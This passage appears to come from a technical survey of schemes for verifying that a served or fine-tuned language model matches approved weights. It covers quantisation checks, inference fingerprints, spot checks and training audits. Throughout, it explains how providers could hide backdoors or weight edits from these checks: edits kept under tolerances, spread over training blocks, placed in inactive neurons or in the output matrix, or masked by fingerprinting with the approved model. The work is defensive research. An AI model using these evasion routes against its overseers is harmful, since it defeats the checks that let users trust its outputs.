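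Liu and Tsai tested a targeted edit on the Qwen model, which uses the same matrix to read tokens and to score them. Each token has one row of about 1,500 weights. An attacker can raise a token's score on a chosen prompt by moving each weight in its row up or down to match the sign of the activation it multiplies, as in the earlier example of a spread edit. The llama.cpp converter stores this matrix in the 6-bit format, where one step is below 0.1 standard deviations for 95.5% of the weights. Liu and Tsai edited only those weights, by one step each.

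The edit raised the chosen token's score by about 4 points, which changed the model's most likely next word on two of three prompts. The model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". On a factual prompt, it gave a word that had been its tenth choice. On "two plus two equals", it kept its original answer, although the calculation had predicted that the edit would change it.

No weight moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations, and the edited row makes up about a millionth of the model. The edit therefore passed the checks on the share of weights that moved far, both in each matrix and in the whole model, and the limit on the largest change. These checks measure only how far weights moved, not the direction of the change, which gave the edit its effect.

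Counting the changed weights in each row would probably have caught this edit, because it changed nearly every weight in one row, whereas honest conversions usually change a small fraction of one percent of the weights. But an attacker who knew about the count could spread the edit over more rows or layers. Adding measures makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out.

The experiment shows that passing all these limits doesn't rule out a change to a chosen answer. It covered three prompts on one small model, and Liu and Tsai didn't plant a backdoor that works regardless of the prompt. They confirmed the result by putting the edited matrix into a full-precision copy of the model instead of running the complete 4-bit file.

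### Making conversions reproducible

Liu and Tsai conclude that people should make the conversion reproducible and go back to exact hashes. If every honest conversion of the same model gives the same bytes, a checker can repeat the conversion, and any edit, targeted or not, changes the hash.

The person who converts the model could sign the 4-bit file instead, but the signature would only prove who made it. Someone who plants a backdoor during conversion can also sign the result. By contrast, repeating the conversion links the 4-bit file to the approved original.

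Nobody can currently do this from published records alone. In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. None recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used to make its files, and the GGUF format has no field for them. Only 19 mentioned the version of llama.cpp. The source weights and any calibration data were available for at most 148.

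They then tried to reproduce eight files from four Qwen repositories that published more information than most. Using only that information, they could reproduce one. The repositories had left out the recipe, which lists the format for each matrix, and the compiler setting for combined multiplication and addition. Publishers often adjust the recipe for "Q4_K_M", so the name alone doesn't identify it. With both details, seven of the eight files came out identical on the x86 machine and five on the ARM machine.

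The two extra failures on ARM were harmless. The machines stored different codes for all-zero blocks, but the codes stand for the same values. The file that failed on both came from an older version of llama.cpp, which adapts to the processor of the machine it is built on. Liu and Tsai tried six set-ups, and none reproduced the file. Honest rebuilds with an older version can also differ from one another. For another model, four rebuilds produced three different files, and none matched the published one.

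Many converters first run the model on sample text to find out which weights matter most, and save the results in a calibration file that guides the rounding. Liu and Tsai repeated this step on the same text, and none of the 186 lists of values matched the published ones exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, but converting the model with the recomputed values changed 141 of its 335 matrices. The publisher therefore has to supply the original calibration file, with a hash.

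Under one proposal, the converter signs a list that identifies the source weights, the recipe, the calibration file, the program version and the build settings. Independent people repeat the conversion and record the results in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards. Users can check the log without converting anything, and one honest person repeating the conversion is enough to expose a tampered file.

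A match proves only that the 4-bit file came from the listed inputs. It does not protect against a model designed to misbehave after rounding, as in *Mind the Gap*, or against a calibration file chosen to steer the rounding.

The experiments also left most conversion methods untested. They covered Qwen models with up to 14 billion weights and one small IBM model, all converted on CPUs. Some popular methods run on GPUs, where the order of additions can vary, so one compiler setting may not be enough to make them reproducible.

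### Checking parts of a file

To repeat a whole conversion, a checker has to download the full-precision model, which is about 14 gigabytes for seven billion weights. A checker might prefer to sample a few pieces. The publisher can make this possible by building a Merkle tree, hashing each piece of the file and then repeatedly hashing the hashes in pairs until one remains. A checker who has that last hash can verify any piece with a short list of other hashes from the tree.

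If the file has *N* pieces, someone has altered *m* of them, and the checker examines *k* at random, the chance of finding at least one altered piece is

1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

which is at least 1 − e^(−km/N). A seven-billion-weight model has about 27 million superblocks. To have a 95% chance of catching 100 altered ones, the checker must examine about 800,000, or 3% of the file. A targeted edit like the one to the Qwen row may affect only six superblocks, and then the checker needs 39% of the file. For a single altered superblock, the figure is 95%.

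Sampling therefore works well against spread edits and badly against few-bit edits. If an attacker changes every piece, opening any one reveals the edit, provided the checker compares it exactly. *PoGO* (2025), a scheme for checking training on a public network, opens one random 10-megabyte piece and allows for rounding when it compares the weights with their 4-bit version. A seven-billion-weight model in float32 has about 2,800 such pieces, so one opened piece would include a single altered weight about 0.04% of the time, and the allowance for rounding could still hide the change. *PoGO* acknowledges that one piece is unlikely to expose a sophisticated forgery unless it covers many weights, and suggests opening several.

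*Training Witnesses* (2026) combines sampling with a method that catches sparse edits. The method multiplies each weight matrix by a small set of random vectors and records a hash of the results. Each result combines all the weights in a row, so with *r* random vectors, an edit to a row can leave every result unchanged only if it changes more than *r* weights in that row. An attacker must either make a sparse edit, which changes the hash, or change many weights, which sampling is more likely to catch.

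When nobody can repeat a conversion exactly, the remaining option is to have trusted hardware carry it out. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the model's owner sends the encrypted weights to a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement about the program it ran. The program quantises the model and publishes the hashes of the original and the result together. Anyone can then compare a 4-bit file with the published hash, without a tolerance and without seeing the original weights, but they have to trust the hardware and the conversion program. Liu and Tsai treat this as a fallback, because the signed statement shows that an approved program ran on the listed inputs but not that the program is sound.

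## Comparing activations and outputs

Checking the weights requires access to the machine that holds them, which customers of a cloud service usually don't have. They see only their requests and the answers. But anyone who has the approved weights can run a request again and compare the results. Schemes for doing this mostly follow the same steps:

1. The model's owner publishes a hash of the approved weights, so that everyone agrees on the reference model.
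2. The provider answers a request and commits to the result by sending a hash of it, sometimes with a summary of the activations.
3. The checker decides whether to test this request and, if so, runs it on the reference model.
4. The checker accepts the answer if the two sets of numbers differ by less than a threshold.

The provider has to commit before the checker chooses which requests to test, because otherwise it could use the approved model only for those requests. Only the comparison in step 4 gives evidence that the provider used the approved weights, and only for the request that the checker reran. The hash in step 1 doesn't prove this.

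### How TAO settles a dispute

Yao and colleagues designed TAO for models whose weights are public, or at least available to the checker. The provider posts one hash that covers the approved weights, the model's structure, the request and the answer, and puts down a deposit. If nobody objects within a set time, the answer stands.

A challenger who reruns the request and finds too large a difference in the final output can open a dispute. The provider then splits the model's sequence of operations into pieces and posts hashes of the numbers that enter and leave each piece. The challenger reruns the pieces and picks the first one whose output differs too much. The two repeat this process on that piece until a single operation remains, such as one matrix multiplication. With two pieces per round, this took 11 to 13 rounds on the four models that Yao and colleagues tried, and the challenger used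 between 0.4 and 1.2 times as much computing as an ordinary run. A provider who loses the dispute forfeits the deposit.

TAO can therefore compare the output of any operation, but it compares intermediate outputs only after someone has rerun the request and found that the final output differs.

### Worst-case bounds and measured thresholds

TAO has two ways to decide whether a difference in the last operation is too large. One is a bound that follows from the rules of arithmetic. Each float32 addition has a relative rounding error of at most *u* = 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. For a sum of *n* numbers, the total error is at most about

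(n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

This deterministic bound assumes that every rounding error pushes the sum in the same direction. Yao and colleagues also use a probabilistic bound, which treats the errors as independent and zero on average. It replaces n − 1 with 4√(n − 1) and holds with at least 99.93% probability.

For example, suppose an activation is the sum of 4,096 products, each about 0.02 in size. The deterministic bound allows an error of 0.02, and the probabilistic bound allows 0.00125. If the computer adds the products one by one, the real error is typically about 0.000001.

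The other way is to measure how much honest runs differ. Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs through each model on four types of GPU (RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100). For each operation and each pair of GPUs, they computed the absolute and relative difference of every number in the output and recorded the percentiles of these differences, from smallest to largest. They set the threshold at each percentile to the highest value across all pairs and inputs, multiplied by a safety factor of 3.

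Percentiles can be compared across outputs of different lengths, even though a longer prompt produces more activations. They also stop an attacker from making every difference as large as the largest one allowed. If honest runs have one large difference among thousands of tiny ones, a run with thousands of large differences fails the check.

Average differences were mostly between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, although a few operations had much larger ones. The differences did not grow steadily with depth. In the two language models, BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case bounds. In ResNet-152, an image classifier, they were often about as large as the bounds.

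The thresholds raised no false alarms in tests with 1,000 honest inputs. That is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%, which could still mean many false disputes on a busy service. Results from a new type of GPU or a new software library may also differ by more than the thresholds allow, so somebody has to measure again whenever the provider's hardware or software changes.

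### An attacker who alters activations

Yao and colleagues tested how much harm a provider could do within the limits by simulating one who knows the model, the request and all the thresholds. This attacker can add a small number to any activation while the model runs. The attacker uses gradient descent to adjust these additions, trying to make a chosen wrong answer score higher than the right one, and trims them back to the allowed size after each step.

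They attacked five wrong answers for each input. To choose them, they ranked the possible answers by how far their scores were below the top score, divided the ranking into fifths and picked one answer at random from each fifth. The ranges below cover the five groups:

| Model | Success within calibrated thresholds | Success within probabilistic bounds | Success within deterministic bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
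| BERT-large | 0% | 0% | 14.6% to 58.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0.6% to 2.4% | 6.4% to 12.6% |

The result for calibrated thresholds comes from 1,250 attacks per model and held with limits up to three times as wide. The deterministic bounds are clearly too loose for language models. The probabilistic bounds leave a small opening for attacks on Qwen3-8B, so TAO has a committee of several independent people who rerun the operation and vote using the calibrated thresholds when a disputed result lies within the worst-case bound. This works only if most of them are honest.

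But the targets were mostly very unlikely answers. Qwen3-8B chooses among about 150,000 tokens, so even the closest fifth contains about 30,000, and a random one of these scored roughly 18 points below the top token. The failed attacks still narrowed the gap by about 0.8 points within the calibrated limits and by about 2 points within limits three times as wide. A token 2 points behind the top one is about seven times less likely, and in ordinary text the runner-up is often that close. An attacker who only wanted to swap the top two tokens might therefore succeed quite often.

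Yao and colleagues suggest a fixed rule for near-ties, such as always taking the token that comes first in a set order when the scores are within an agreed margin. This would help honest runs agree and would stop the provider from choosing between the tokens. But the margin would have to be at least as wide as the shift an attacker can cause, and with a margin of 2 points the rule would often replace the model's top-scoring token. Möller and colleagues showed that near-ties cause the same trouble in classifiers by preparing models that answer differently on different GPUs.

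### Altered weights were outside the test

The attacker in these experiments could not alter the weights or the model's structure, because Yao and colleagues assume the published hashes fix both. The hashes do determine which weights the challenger uses, but nothing prevents a provider from computing with other weights. The change can be detected only when somebody reruns a request that it affects.

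Leaving out altered weights matters little when testing a single request. Altering a weight changes some activations, and the simulated attacker could already change activations more freely. The omission matters more over many requests, because an attacker who alters a weight does the work once instead of calculating new activation changes for every request. The edit can then stay inactive until a trigger arrives.

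Yao and colleagues also argue that targeted cheating against TAO is unprofitable, because finding the right changes to the activations costs far more than the provider earns from the request. That argument doesn't apply to a backdoor in the weights, which costs nothing extra per request.

### Checking tokens instead of activations

A checker can rerun a language model faster than the provider first ran it, often three to five times faster according to *DiFR*. The provider has to generate the answer one token at a time, but the checker already has the whole answer and can feed it through the model at once.

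The only extra data the token check in *DiFR* needs from the provider is the random seed. Language models usually choose tokens partly at random. A common method adds a random number to each token's score and picks the highest total. With the same seed, the checker can reproduce those numbers and work out which token the reference model would have chosen.

If the provider's token matches the checker's, its penalty is 0. If not, the penalty is the gap between the two tokens' totals on the checker's machine. Suppose the checker gets 12.3 for "cat" and 12.1 for "dog". A provider who returned "dog" gets a penalty of 0.2, which rounding could explain. A provider who returned a word with a total of 5 gets a penalty of 7.3. The checker caps very large penalties, averages them over many tokens, and compares the average with those from honest runs.

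More than 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. The tests on Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models covered several kinds of cheating and error:

| Change | Tokens needed to detect it reliably |
|---|---|
| 4-bit weights instead of bfloat16 | About 300 in the best case |
| Lower precision for cached activations | About 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Randomness setting (temperature) of 1.1 instead of 1.0, same type of GPU | A few thousand |
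| The same temperature change on Qwen3-30B-A3B, with honest runs from several GPU types | Not reliably detected |

In the last row, differences between A100 and H200 GPUs made the honest range so wide that the change in temperature fell within it. For the same model, another software library produced differences about as large as lower precision did, so the researchers left it out of the honest range. Someone has to decide which set-ups count as honest, and each one added makes the check less sensitive.

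The method suits changes that affect every answer better than it suits backdoors, because it caps large penalties and averages over thousands of tokens. If one answer in a thousand is badly wrong, the average barely changes. In tests with a sampling fault that affected a random 1% of tokens, the check found the fault easily in Llama, but in the larger Qwen model it had to combine the penalties differently, giving more weight to rare, large ones. A checker who worries about triggers should also look at the worst answers individually.

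### Fingerprints of activations

Tokens carry little information, since a slightly different model usually produces the same one. *DiFR* therefore includes a second check that compares activations. A single token can have 4,096 or more activations at one layer, which is too much data to send, so the provider multiplies them by a random matrix that both sides know, reducing them to between 2 and 32 numbers. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so if the full lists of activations are far apart, the short lists usually are too. This check detected 4-bit weights after two tokens.

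TOPLOC, a 2025 method that *DiFR* uses for comparison, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the final hidden layer. It uses one threshold for all models, which is too loose to detect quantisation reliably. When *DiFR* fitted a threshold to each model, the same recorded activations were enough to detect 4-bit weights within a few tokens. Random projections were at least as accurate for the same amount of data in *DiFR*'s tests.

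Both kinds of fingerprint show that the approved model would produce the reported activations when reading the answer, but not that it wrote the answer. A dishonest provider can have an altered model write the text, run the approved model over it, and send the fingerprint from that second run, which will match perfectly. A provider trying to save money gains nothing this way, because it still has to run the approved model, but an attacker who wants a customer to receive a particular wrong answer may not mind the expense.

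The token check closes this gap, since the altered model's tokens won't match those the approved model would have chosen with that seed. Without a shared seed, the checker can ask for answers at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. But the provider can see this setting and use the approved model only for those requests. A dishonest provider may also recognise test inputs designed to be unusually sensitive to tampering, as *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) found with image classifiers.

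### Spot checks inside the model

A customer without a GPU can't rerun a large language model. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the full rerun by checking a few of the model's calculations. The provider treats the activations as points on a polynomial and publishes a 48-byte commitment to that polynomial. The provider then can't change any activation without failing the later checks.

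The checker then picks some layers and asks for a few activations from each, along with the inputs used to compute them. A short proof shows that these values match the commitment. The checker recomputes the activations from the approved weights and accepts the provider's values if the difference is within a tolerance. For a 512-token answer that Llama-2-13B took about 10 seconds to generate, this process took the provider 0.1 seconds and the checker 0.012 seconds.

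Of the fingerprinting and spot-checking studies here, this one has the most direct tests of changed weights. Baser and colleagues compared their detection rates with TOPLOC's:

| What the provider did | TOPLOC | Spot checks |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced weight matrices with simpler approximations | 73% | 92% |
| Ran 4-bit arithmetic and reported 16-bit | 62% | 90% |
| Skipped layers | 97% | 99% |

They also added random noise to the weights, scaled to each layer's natural variation. The spot checks had a median detection rate 12% higher than TOPLOC's. But adding noise, simplifying matrices and lowering precision all change many weights at once, so they are much easier to find by sampling than a few flipped bits.

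The guarantee depends on the same kind of sampling formula as checking pieces of a file. If the checker picks an altered layer with probability *p*, a share *ρ* of its activations is wrong by more than the tolerance, and the checker samples *k* of them, the chance of catching the change is at least about

p × [1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ]

If an altered weight feeds one of a layer's 4,096 outputs, *ρ* is 1/4,096. Even if the checker always picks the right layer, sampling 100 activations catches the change only 2.4% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it takes about 12,000 samples. Checking later layers doesn't help, because the checker recomputes them from the numbers the provider committed to, so they match even though their input is wrong.

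The choice of layers is another weak point. Checking the most influential layers first is efficient, but a provider who knows the rule can alter a different layer. Baser and colleagues simulated such a provider. With a fixed choice of layers, the checker missed every change, although only 4% of the changes affected the output. With a random choice, it missed 20% of the changes, and about half of those affected the output, so harmful misses rose from 4% to 11% of attempts. However, random choice meant the attacker could not be sure that any given layer would go unchecked.

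### Random sums on every request

Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, check the GPU's calculations as they happen instead of testing a sample afterwards. (They are a different group from the one that attacked compiled models.) The customer trusts the processor's trusted execution environment, or enclave, but not the GPU. The GPU does most of the heavy calculations in attention, the part of a language model that lets each token draw on earlier ones, and the enclave checks the results before accepting them.

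The check relies on an old shortcut for matrix multiplication. Suppose the GPU claims that A × B = C. Repeating the multiplication would be slow, so the enclave draws a secret list of random numbers *w* and compares

A × (B × w) with C × w

Computing each side only requires multiplying matrices by lists, which is far less work. If one number in C is wrong by *d*, the two sides differ by *d* times a random number, and the GPU can't be programmed to avoid this because *w* is secret.

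Rounding makes the two sides differ slightly even for honest results, so Chen and colleagues set the tolerance at twice the largest difference they saw in honest runs. They repeat the check ten times with different random numbers from a bell curve. By their formula, all ten checks miss a single error exactly as large as the tolerance about 2% of the time, and an error half that size 63% of the time. They practically never all miss an error ten times the tolerance.

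Attention also uses exponentials, which this shortcut can't handle. The enclave instead takes the GPU's claimed value of e^s for each score *s*, raises it to a secret whole-number power, multiplies the powers together and takes one logarithm. If the GPU's values are correct, the logarithm equals the sum of the scores, each multiplied by its secret number. The enclave therefore computes one logarithm per row instead of thousands of exponentials.

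On Qwen3-14B, the checks were 11 to 20 times faster than repeating the calculations in the enclave. In tests, each of the four checks caught all 1,000 alterations of at least 0.01 to numbers returned by the GPU and rejected none of 1,000 unaltered results. In a separate test on four models, the output scores differed from those of ordinary inference by at most about 0.003, and the top token was always the same.

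These tests did not cover weight edits. They checked multiplications of activations by other activations, and the weights are used in the steps before and after. For those steps, Chen and colleagues rely on earlier systems that use the same shortcut with whole numbers. If the enclave holds the approved weights and applies such a check to every multiplication that uses them, an altered weight on the GPU will almost certainly cause a rejection whenever it changes a result, so the checker doesn't need to guess which requests to test.

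### One altered weight

Consider the OneFlip edit again, which moves one weight by 1.125. If the activation it multiplies is 0.5, the output shifts by

1.125 × 0.5 = 0.56

This difference of 0.56 is at least 50,000 times the typical difference between honest float32 runs. The weight feeds only one output among thousands, so the median difference won't change, but the largest one will. For TAO to accept 0.56 with a safety factor of 3, some honest run would need to have differed by at least 0.19 in the same operation. An edit to individual weights can therefore be easy to miss in a norm over the whole model but obvious in an activation.

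If the activation is exactly 0, the output doesn't change, and no threshold can catch the edit. In image classifiers that set negative activations to zero, a neuron's activation can be zero on most pictures. Llama and Qwen models use a smoother function that rarely gives exactly zero. For an input of −5 it gives about −0.03, and multiplying that by 1.125 still shifts the result by about 0.04. In float32, a checker would detect this on almost any request.

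OneFlip would also be easy to find this way. On an ordinary image, the flip in Li and colleagues' example shifts the target class's score by 0.11, thousands of times more than honest error. An attacker who expects activation checks would choose a neuron that is inactive on ordinary inputs, as Hong and colleagues did when they adjusted the biases of their handcrafted backdoors.

Detecting a neuron like that depends on whether the checker reruns a request that activates it. If a fraction *q* of requests activate it, the chance that *r* random reruns all miss it is (1 − *q*)ʳ.

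| Requests that activate the weight | Chance that 1,000 reruns miss it | Reruns needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Practically 0 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | About 3 million |

A test set may never contain the trigger, so the checker has to sample live requests, including the attacker's. If the checker reruns a random 1% of them, there is an even chance that none of the first 69 requests with the trigger is checked. That may be acceptable for a spam filter but not for a system that approves payments.

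### Where a check can miss an active weight

Some schemes can miss the edit even on a request that activates the weight. The clearest case is the output matrix, where *TFL* made most of its flips. TOPLOC computes its fingerprint from the activations that go into this matrix. Changing the matrix alters the scores but not those activations, so the fingerprint of the finished answer matches exactly. The same applies to any fingerprint of the final hidden layer.

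A change earlier in the model can also escape TOPLOC. Baser and colleagues point out that if every final activation moves by less than the tolerance, and the 128th largest is well above the 129th, the top 128 positions stay the same and their values barely change.

| Scheme | What the checker compares | Can it miss an active altered weight? |
|---|---|---|
| TAO | Final output, then single operations in a dispute | Unlikely in float32, if someone reruns the request |
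| Token check in *DiFR* | Tokens, given the same random seed | Yes, if the tokens stay the same or the average hides one bad answer |
| Projected activations in *DiFR* | A few random combinations of activations | Yes, if the edit comes after the layer it reads |
| TOPLOC | The 128 largest activations in the final hidden layer | Yes, if the edit is in the output matrix or barely moves those values |
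| TensorCommitments | A sample of activations from some layers | Usually, if only one output in a layer changes |
| Verifiable attention | Random sums of all the attention results | Yes, without a separate check of the steps that use weights |

Lower precision makes this harder. The fingerprints in *DiFR* come from models running in bfloat16, where rounding alone can change a value between 1 and 2 by up to 0.004. Suppose two honest runs differ by 0.01 in each of 4,096 activations. The distance between their activations is then 0.01 × √4,096 = 0.64. Shifting one activation by 0.56 raises the distance only to √(0.64² + 0.56²) ≈ 0.85. A check on one token might miss this change, but a check on several would probably catch it. A check on the largest single difference, as in TAO, would catch it more easily.

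### Spread edits under a tolerance

A spread edit affects the output on nearly every input, because it changes many weights and nearly every input activates some of them. Even the earlier edit of 0.001 per weight typically shifts a score by 0.06 on unrelated inputs. In float32, that shift is thousands of times larger than typical honest error, so rerunning almost any request would expose the edit.

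To stay hidden, the attacker has to shrink the edit until its effect on ordinary requests fits within the tolerance. With 4,096 inputs, the edit can then shift the score on the trigger by about 64 times the tolerance. The result depends heavily on precision:

| Tolerance on each output | Largest shift on the trigger, for one score |
|---|---|
| 0.00003 (three times the typical upper value in float32) | 0.002 |
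| 0.01 (possible in bfloat16) | 0.64 |

A shift of 0.002 changes an answer only if the top two scores are almost tied, while a shift of 0.64 can change a close decision. An attacker who edits several layers may be able to combine several shifts of the larger size. Letting the checker ask the provider to rerun a disputed request in float32 would remove most of the attacker's room for such shifts, as long as the provider uses the same weights and the checker has some reason to dispute that request.

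## Checking fine-tuning by recomputing parts of it

Customers often pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model on their own data. The correct weights don't exist until training ends, so nobody has an approved copy to hash. But the two sides can agree beforehand on the starting weights, the data and the settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps. An auditor who has all of these can repeat some of the training and compare the result with the company's records. Rounding makes the two results differ slightly, so many audits accept a small distance between them.

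### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed this kind of audit as a way for people to prove that they had trained a model, for example in a dispute over who owns it. The trainer saves the weights every *k* steps and records which data each step used. A verifier loads one saved set of weights, repeats the next *k* steps, and accepts the record if

distance(recomputed weights, saved weights) ≤ δ

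To save time, the verifier recomputes only the largest updates in each pass through the data, because a forger's shortcuts should produce large updates.

Attackers found ways around both the threshold and the shortcut. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) forged a training history for a model they had not trained. They placed checkpoints evenly along a straight line from some starting weights to the model's final weights, and recorded a learning rate close to zero. When the verifier repeats a stretch of training, the weights barely move. The next forged checkpoint is also very close, so the distance between it and the verifier's result stays below δ whatever data the forger lists. The forgery passed for ResNet-20 and ResNet-50 even when the verifier repeated every update. Each checkpoint took less computing than running the network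 once on a batch of data.

To fool a verifier who repeats only the five largest updates per pass, Fang and colleagues included five genuine updates with an oversized learning rate and interpolated the rest.

An earlier attack, in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), also exploited the threshold, but took more computing and worked only when δ was large. The same paper notes that recomputation error is usually larger early in training, so one threshold for the whole run is too loose later on. Fang and colleagues suggested requiring the distance to be smaller than both the recorded update and the recomputed one, so that the threshold shrinks with the update. This stopped every attack they knew of, but they could not prove it was the best possible threshold, because the noise depends on the hardware and software.

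These forgers wanted credit for training they had not done, but the same weakness could help someone plant a backdoor. Each recomputation starts from the trainer's last checkpoint, so the trainer can deviate by up to δ in every stretch. For ResNet-20, Fang and colleagues' δ is about 1% of the weights' norm. Garg and colleagues used capped training to put a working backdoor into a ResNet-20, and the edit's norm was 4.2% of the weights' norm. A trainer could spread an edit of that size over five stretches and pass every check, as long as the honest training in between did not undo it.

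### Why auditors repeat short stretches

Rounding error grows as the recomputed stretch of training gets longer. A small error in one activation passes to the next layer, then to the gradients and the updated weights, which change the activations at the next step.

Suppose each step adds a new error of size *e*. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they add up to about e√n after *n* steps. If they point the same way and training also enlarges existing differences by a factor *g* at each step, the total is

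e(gⁿ − 1) / (g − 1)

| Steps repeated | Unrelated errors | Errors that line up and grow by 1% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.8e | 8.3e |
| 100 | 10e | 170e |
| 1,000 | 32e | 2.1 million e |

These are illustrations, since the real rate depends on the model and the learning rate. But in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) saw the same pattern when they trained identical models in float32 on different types of GPU. The weights moved further apart during training, even with the same software, random seed and data order.

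### AFTUNE's blocks

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for customers who may never see the model's weights. It divides a training run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers for a few consecutive steps. For each block, the provider records the activations and gradients that cross its edges, and the weights and optimiser state at its start and end. The customer receives hashes of these records before choosing which blocks to check.

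A program in a trusted execution environment on the provider's side then checks each chosen block:

1. Load the recorded starting weights and incoming activations, and compare their hashes with the ones the customer holds.
2. Run the layers forward and compare the outgoing activations with the record.
3. Run them backward and compare the gradients.
4. Update the weights and compare those too.

Each numerical comparison passes if the relative norm of the difference is at most a threshold τ. Neighbouring blocks share their edges, so the checks link back to the customer's own data and to a hash of the base model, which the provider publishes before signing any contract.

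With blocks of four layers and eight steps, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 examples took 76 seconds instead of 63 and produced 146 gigabytes of records. Checking one block took 48 seconds. Checking all of the run's blocks, well over a hundred, would take more than an hour and a half of processor time, although several machines can share the work. Blocks of two layers and four steps took only 21 seconds each to check but slowed training by 36% instead of 21%.

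As expected, the recomputation error grew with both the number of layers and the number of steps in a block.

### Hostile changes to activations

Jin and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could hide within the tolerance. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and two image models, DINOv2-Giant and ViT-Large.

In the activation experiment, the attacker could add a small change at every block edge while the model answered a request. The attacker used gradient descent to search for the combined change with the smallest Euclidean norm that either altered the model's answer or forced a particular one. The smallest changes were mostly in the later layers, where they had less of the model left to pass through.

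In bfloat16, many of these hostile changes were within or near the range of honest recomputation error, so a threshold tight enough to catch them would also reject many honest runs. In float32, the honest error was three to four orders of magnitude smaller, well below even the smallest hostile change. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend float32 as the minimum precision for checking a model's answers.

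They also argue that a provider rarely has time to run such an optimisation while a customer waits, though they concede this is no guarantee. The argument does not cover weights that the provider altered beforehand.

### Hostile changes to weights

For the weights, Jin and colleagues compared the recomputation error in bfloat16 with the smallest change that would do harm. If θ stands for the weights and Δθ for the change, the backdoor search was:

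minimise ‖Δθ‖, so that inputs with the trigger give the attacker's answer and the error on clean inputs stays near zero

A second search made the model give wrong answers to chosen inputs, without a trigger. In both searches, the attacker could change every weight in the model. Jin and colleagues ran each search on a single input, because an attack that has to work on many inputs needs a larger change.

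The smallest successful changes were orders of magnitude larger than the recomputation error, even though the training ran in bfloat16. This margin is probably wider for weights than for activations because both runs start from identical weights, and a rounding error in a gradient is multiplied by the learning rate (0.00001 for the language models) before it reaches a weight.

The margin may therefore depend on the training method. Jin and colleagues used plain gradient descent by default. AdamW, a popular alternative, rescales each weight's update, so even a weight with a tiny gradient can move by about the full learning rate. Rounding can flip the sign of a tiny gradient, and the weight may then move in opposite directions in the original run and the recomputation. Jin and colleagues compared the two methods on time and storage but not on error.

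They also planted two model-editing backdoors, BadEdit (triggered by a word) and Concept-ROT (triggered by a subject), in layers 7 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B. Each block covered two layers and eight steps. Both attacks produced large deviations in the two affected blocks, so a customer who checked either block would have caught them. This was a fairly easy test, because neither attack is designed to keep its edit small.

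### How far to trust the margin

Jin and colleagues call their figures a lower bound because a practical attack has to work on more than one input. But a better search than gradient descent might find a smaller change even for the same input. A gap of several orders of magnitude is large enough to allow for this, at least if the attacker makes the whole edit in one block.

An attacker can also spread the edit over time, as with proof-of-learning. The Llama run above has 128 steps, or 16 consecutive blocks for any group of layers, so each block needs to hide only a sixteenth of the edit, which barely reduces the margin. A run of 80,000 steps would let the attacker split the edit into 10,000 parts, which could reduce the margin by four orders of magnitude. Jin and colleagues compared the error only with complete edits.

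They also measured every change by its Euclidean norm and did not try few-bit edits. Suppose a provider changes one weight by 1.125, as in the OneFlip example. If weights have a typical size of 0.02, the norm of this change is 1.4% of the norm of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, but only 0.06% of the norm of eight billion weights. Liu and Tsai's targeted edit to one row of a quantised model is harder to detect this way, since its relative norm was below 0.03% even within its own matrix.

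The auditor already has both sets of weights, so adding a limit on the largest single change would take almost no extra computation. Eight steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 normally move a weight by 0.0001 or less, so a jump of 1.125 would be obvious.

### Edits that stay inside one block

A customer who checks only some of the blocks can miss an edit of any size. If the customer checks a random share *p* of the blocks and the provider has tampered with *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is about

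1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Jin and colleagues calculated the chances for Llama-3.1-8B with 2,048 examples and blocks of four layers and eight steps:

| What the provider did | Share of blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped 25% of the steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Replaced 10% of the examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Replaced 10% of the examples | 10%, all among blocks that read the data | 97.8% |
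| Altered 20% of the weights at one step | 30%, at random | 51.4% |
| Altered 10% of the weights at one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

Skipping steps affects many blocks, so checking a small sample is enough to catch it. Replaced examples affect few blocks, but the customer knows where to look. In the last row, the edit fits inside one block, so *k* is 1 and the chance of detection equals the share of blocks checked. For a 95% chance, the customer has to check 95% of the blocks. Smaller blocks reduce the compute each check takes, but they don't raise the chance of catching an edit to a single weight.

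Checking later blocks doesn't help either. They start from the altered weights, and the provider can train honestly from there, so they all pass.

Jin and colleagues reply that the provider can't know which blocks the customer will pick, and that being caught once would destroy the customer's trust. That risk should deter a company that depends on its reputation, but it is less likely to deter an intruder or a disgruntled employee who needs to tamper only once.

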